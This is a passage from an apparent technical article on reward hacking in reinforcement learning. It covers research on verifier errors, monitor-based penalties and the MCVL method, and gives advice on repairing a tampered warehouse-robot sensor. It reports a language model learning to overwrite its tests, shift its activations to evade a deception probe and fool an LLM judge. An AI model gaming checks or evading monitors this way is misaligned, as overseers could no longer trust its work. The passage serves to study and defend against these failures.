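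The measurement has to use evidence from outside the training process. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for agents rewarded by a fixed automatic checker. Like Everitt and colleagues' mirror-image argument, the proof compares two worlds with the same observed rewards. In the first, every answer that passes the checker is right, and in the second, some are wrong. A monitor that uses only the training record must raise alarms equally often in both worlds, and every alarm in the first is false.

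For the same reason, no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer wrong answers without risking right ones. Moya and colleagues avoid this limit by auditing some of the accepted answers and using the results to correct the training. In their language-model experiment, correctness had been falling while the checker's reward rose, and the correction reversed the fall. The proof doesn't rule out detectors that use outside knowledge, such as a probe trained on a trusted set.

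### Testing monitors during training

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tests what happens when a detector affects an agent's reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 992 programming problems. The model earned 0.5 points for a program that could run and another 3 for passing the tests, but it could also pass by replacing the tests with its own. Each training run had 400 steps of 256 answers, and the researchers repeated each set-up ten times.

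One kind of monitor was a probe trained on examples of deception in other tasks, which read the model's internal activations. The other was a judge, a much larger language model that read the answers. The basic version of each subtracted 3 points from every answer it flagged.

In most runs, the model still learned to cheat. In runs with the probe, it first learned cheats that the probe already missed. Later, its activations shifted so that the probe detected even fewer of them. In runs with the judge, the model increasingly gave answers that the judge wrongly classified as honest work.

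For comparison, the researchers simulated monitors that knew the truth but gave the wrong verdict at random in a fixed share of cases. These monitors had no weak spots for the model to find. At 90% accuracy, cheating earns an average of

0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points.

An honest answer passes the tests about 35% of the time, and the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest answers, so honest work earns

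0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points.

In general, if *q* is the chance that an honest answer passes and *a* is the monitor's accuracy, honest work pays better when

*a* > 1 − *q* ÷ 2.

For *q* = 0.35, the monitor must be more than 82.5% accurate. But even the simulated monitor with 70% accuracy did at least as well as the real probe and judge, which were both at least 70% accurate before training. How a monitor's errors are distributed can therefore matter more than how many it makes.

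The formula also suggests that cheating should be less attractive when the problems are easier, and the experimental results are consistent with this. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in all the runs on the hard problems, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest set. Cheating also took hold about 70 steps later on the easier problems.

Weak or infrequent penalties barely reduced cheating, while stronger ones suppressed it but encouraged the model to evade the probe. When the penalty rose with the probe's score and had double the usual weight, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

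Dropping the flagged answers prevented the shift in the model's internal numbers, but the model still learned cheats that the probe had missed from the start. This matches the table above, where dropping weakens both the pressure to evade detection and the pressure to stop cheating. Dropping flagged answers brought no benefit with the judge.

A more specialised probe worked better. The researchers trained it on cheating from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe in place, the model never learned to cheat and the probe kept working. The probe also suppressed cheating in seven new runs, but in those the model's internal numbers shifted away from what the probe could detect. A detector can therefore get worse even when the cheating rate stays low.

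Keeping a second judge in reserve may offer less protection than it seems to. In three runs, the judge used in training lost 43% of its accuracy, and three other judges that played no part in those runs lost 30% to 34% on the same answers. An audit that runs the original tests wouldn't share the judges' weaknesses, because it doesn't depend on how an answer reads.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to two other tasks, using more sensitive monitors, easier problems, and either a stronger judge or a probe that dropped answers. In a medical chat task, both the judge and the probe reduced how often the model agreed with a patient's wrong diagnosis to the rate of a model trained without an incentive to agree. In a task that gave the model an incentive to invent facts for biographies, the stronger judge stopped the cheating, while the probe reduced it by only 9%.

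All these results come from one small model and three text tasks with known loopholes. None of the tasks involved sensors, and the researchers could label every cheat, which designers facing an unknown trick can't do.

### Forecasting what an experience would teach

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (MCVL) doesn't need a detector trained on cheats. It applies the idea of judging plans by the current reward function to single experiences. An experience consists of a situation, an action, the observed reward and the situation that follows. Before the agent learns from one, the method forecasts what it would teach:

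1. The agent first learns from starting data without tampering. It builds a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action, and a value estimate, which predicts the rewards that will follow.
2. If the observed reward of a new experience is close to the prediction, the agent accepts it without further checks.
3. Otherwise, the method makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
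4. It runs both copies from the same starting situations and scores their behaviour with the original agent's present estimates.
5. If the copy with the new experience scores lower, the method rejects the experience and resets the environment. Otherwise, the agent keeps it.

For a run of *n* steps, the score is

R₀ + γR₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ,

where each R is a predicted reward, Q is the estimated value of everything after step *n*, and γ is the discount factor.

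The long forecast is necessary because a single training step barely changes what the agent does. In the grid tasks, the copies normally trained for 5,000 steps before the comparison. A version that compared behaviour before and after one step did not reliably prevent reward hacking.

Two of the tests simulated faulty sensors on robots. In the first, a four-legged robot earned a large bonus if it moved fast and hit the ground hard, as if the impacts had overloaded an accelerometer and inflated the measured speed. In the second, a running robot earned a bonus when its front end came close to the ground at high speed, as if an optical sensor had begun to overestimate its speed. In both tests, the true reward excluded the bonus.

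Ordinary agents learned to exploit the false rewards in these two tasks, in a robot arm task with a reward button, and in four small grid worlds. Over ten runs per task, agents using MCVL performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The running robot's average was slightly lower, possibly because MCVL sometimes rejected useful experiences.

A simpler method did as well as MCVL on all three robot tasks. The researchers froze the reward model after the starting phase and let the agent keep learning from the model's predictions instead of the observed rewards. This matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed badly in a grid world where the frozen model had errors, but MCVL did not. The robot experiments are therefore clearer evidence for using a trusted reward model than for the forecasting step.

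The researchers also tried keeping rejected experiences and giving them a large negative reward, but this worked less well than discarding them. The penalties stopped the forecast copies from learning the trick, so the comparison was less likely to show that the trick was harmful the next time it occurred.

### The 2ε guarantee and its limits

If every score is within ε of the true reward that the copy would earn, MCVL is guaranteed to reject any experience that lowers the true reward by more than 2ε and to accept any that raises it by more than 2ε.

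Suppose each copy's score is within ε = 3 points of its true reward, and the copy without the experience would earn a true reward of 80. Its score is then at least 77. If the copy with the experience would earn 70, its score is at most 73, so the method rejects the experience. If it would earn 76, its score could be as high as 79, and the method might accept the experience. The guarantee covers one experience at a time, so many small losses could still add up. It also doesn't ensure that ε is small.

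Accurate scores depend on starting data that is free of tampering. In one grid task, an agent without this data did no better than an ordinary agent, but all ten runs succeeded after 300 steps of training on it. The robots' data came from random movements, which were unlikely to trigger the faults. That wouldn't work for the clumsy warehouse robot, which double-counts a parcel in 1% of its first attempts. A thousand random attempts would include about ten double counts, so someone would have to check the data first.

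MCVL also needs a way to predict what the copies would do. In all but one test, the researchers used the simulator itself for this. One grid world had a bucket that made every tomato plant look watered, much like a picture taped over a camera. MCVL prevented the agent from exploiting the bucket only when the researchers supplied a model that tracked the plants' true condition. For a real warehouse, the designers would have to build such a model.

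A carton with a brick inside would probably pass the check. It earns one point, as the reward model predicts for a carton with the right label and weight, so the method would accept it at the second step. A double count is easier to catch because two points for one parcel don't match the prediction. Even when the method worked, training the robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

### Repairing the sensor and rechecking old rewards

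If the designers only remove the suspect attempts and resume training, the robot can discover the trick again because the sensor hasn't been fixed. They should stop using the affected sensor for reward until they know whether the cause is tampering, an ordinary fault or a false alarm. Haven skipped this step when it cancelled the first customer's policy. If the robot can lean on the scale, for example, the designers could put a guard around the scale or do the weighing somewhere the arm can't reach.

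The next step is to add the case to the tests, as Ghosh did by turning each new flaw into a scripted cheat. The designers should vary the trick, because a detector that passes a test with one exact movement could still miss the same movement from the other side. They should also keep some versions out of the detector's training data to measure whether it recognises a trick it hasn't seen.

Riot did something similar before it launched Valorant on consoles, when it had no data on how people cheat there. According to Chavez, Riot's staff cheated in their own practice matches, with different settings and levels of skill, to produce examples they could label with certainty. The resulting detectors led to a ban within hours of the launch. Cheats began to adapt that weekend, so Riot had to keep updating the detectors.

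Finally, the designers have to recheck the rewards the agent received before anyone noticed the tampering. If they discover double counting after the third round in the earlier training example, when it makes up 54% of attempts, going back one round would still leave it at 24%. They would do better to return to the copy saved before training, where it was 1%, and retrain with the repaired sensor.

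The designers also need to clean the stored data. Some training methods reuse old experiences thousands of times, so a false reward can keep shaping the agent long after the repair. If the designers have kept the original readings, they can run the corrected scoring program on them to find every label that earned two points. Someone still has to open the cartons on the shelf to find the bricks, preferably before the next orders ship.
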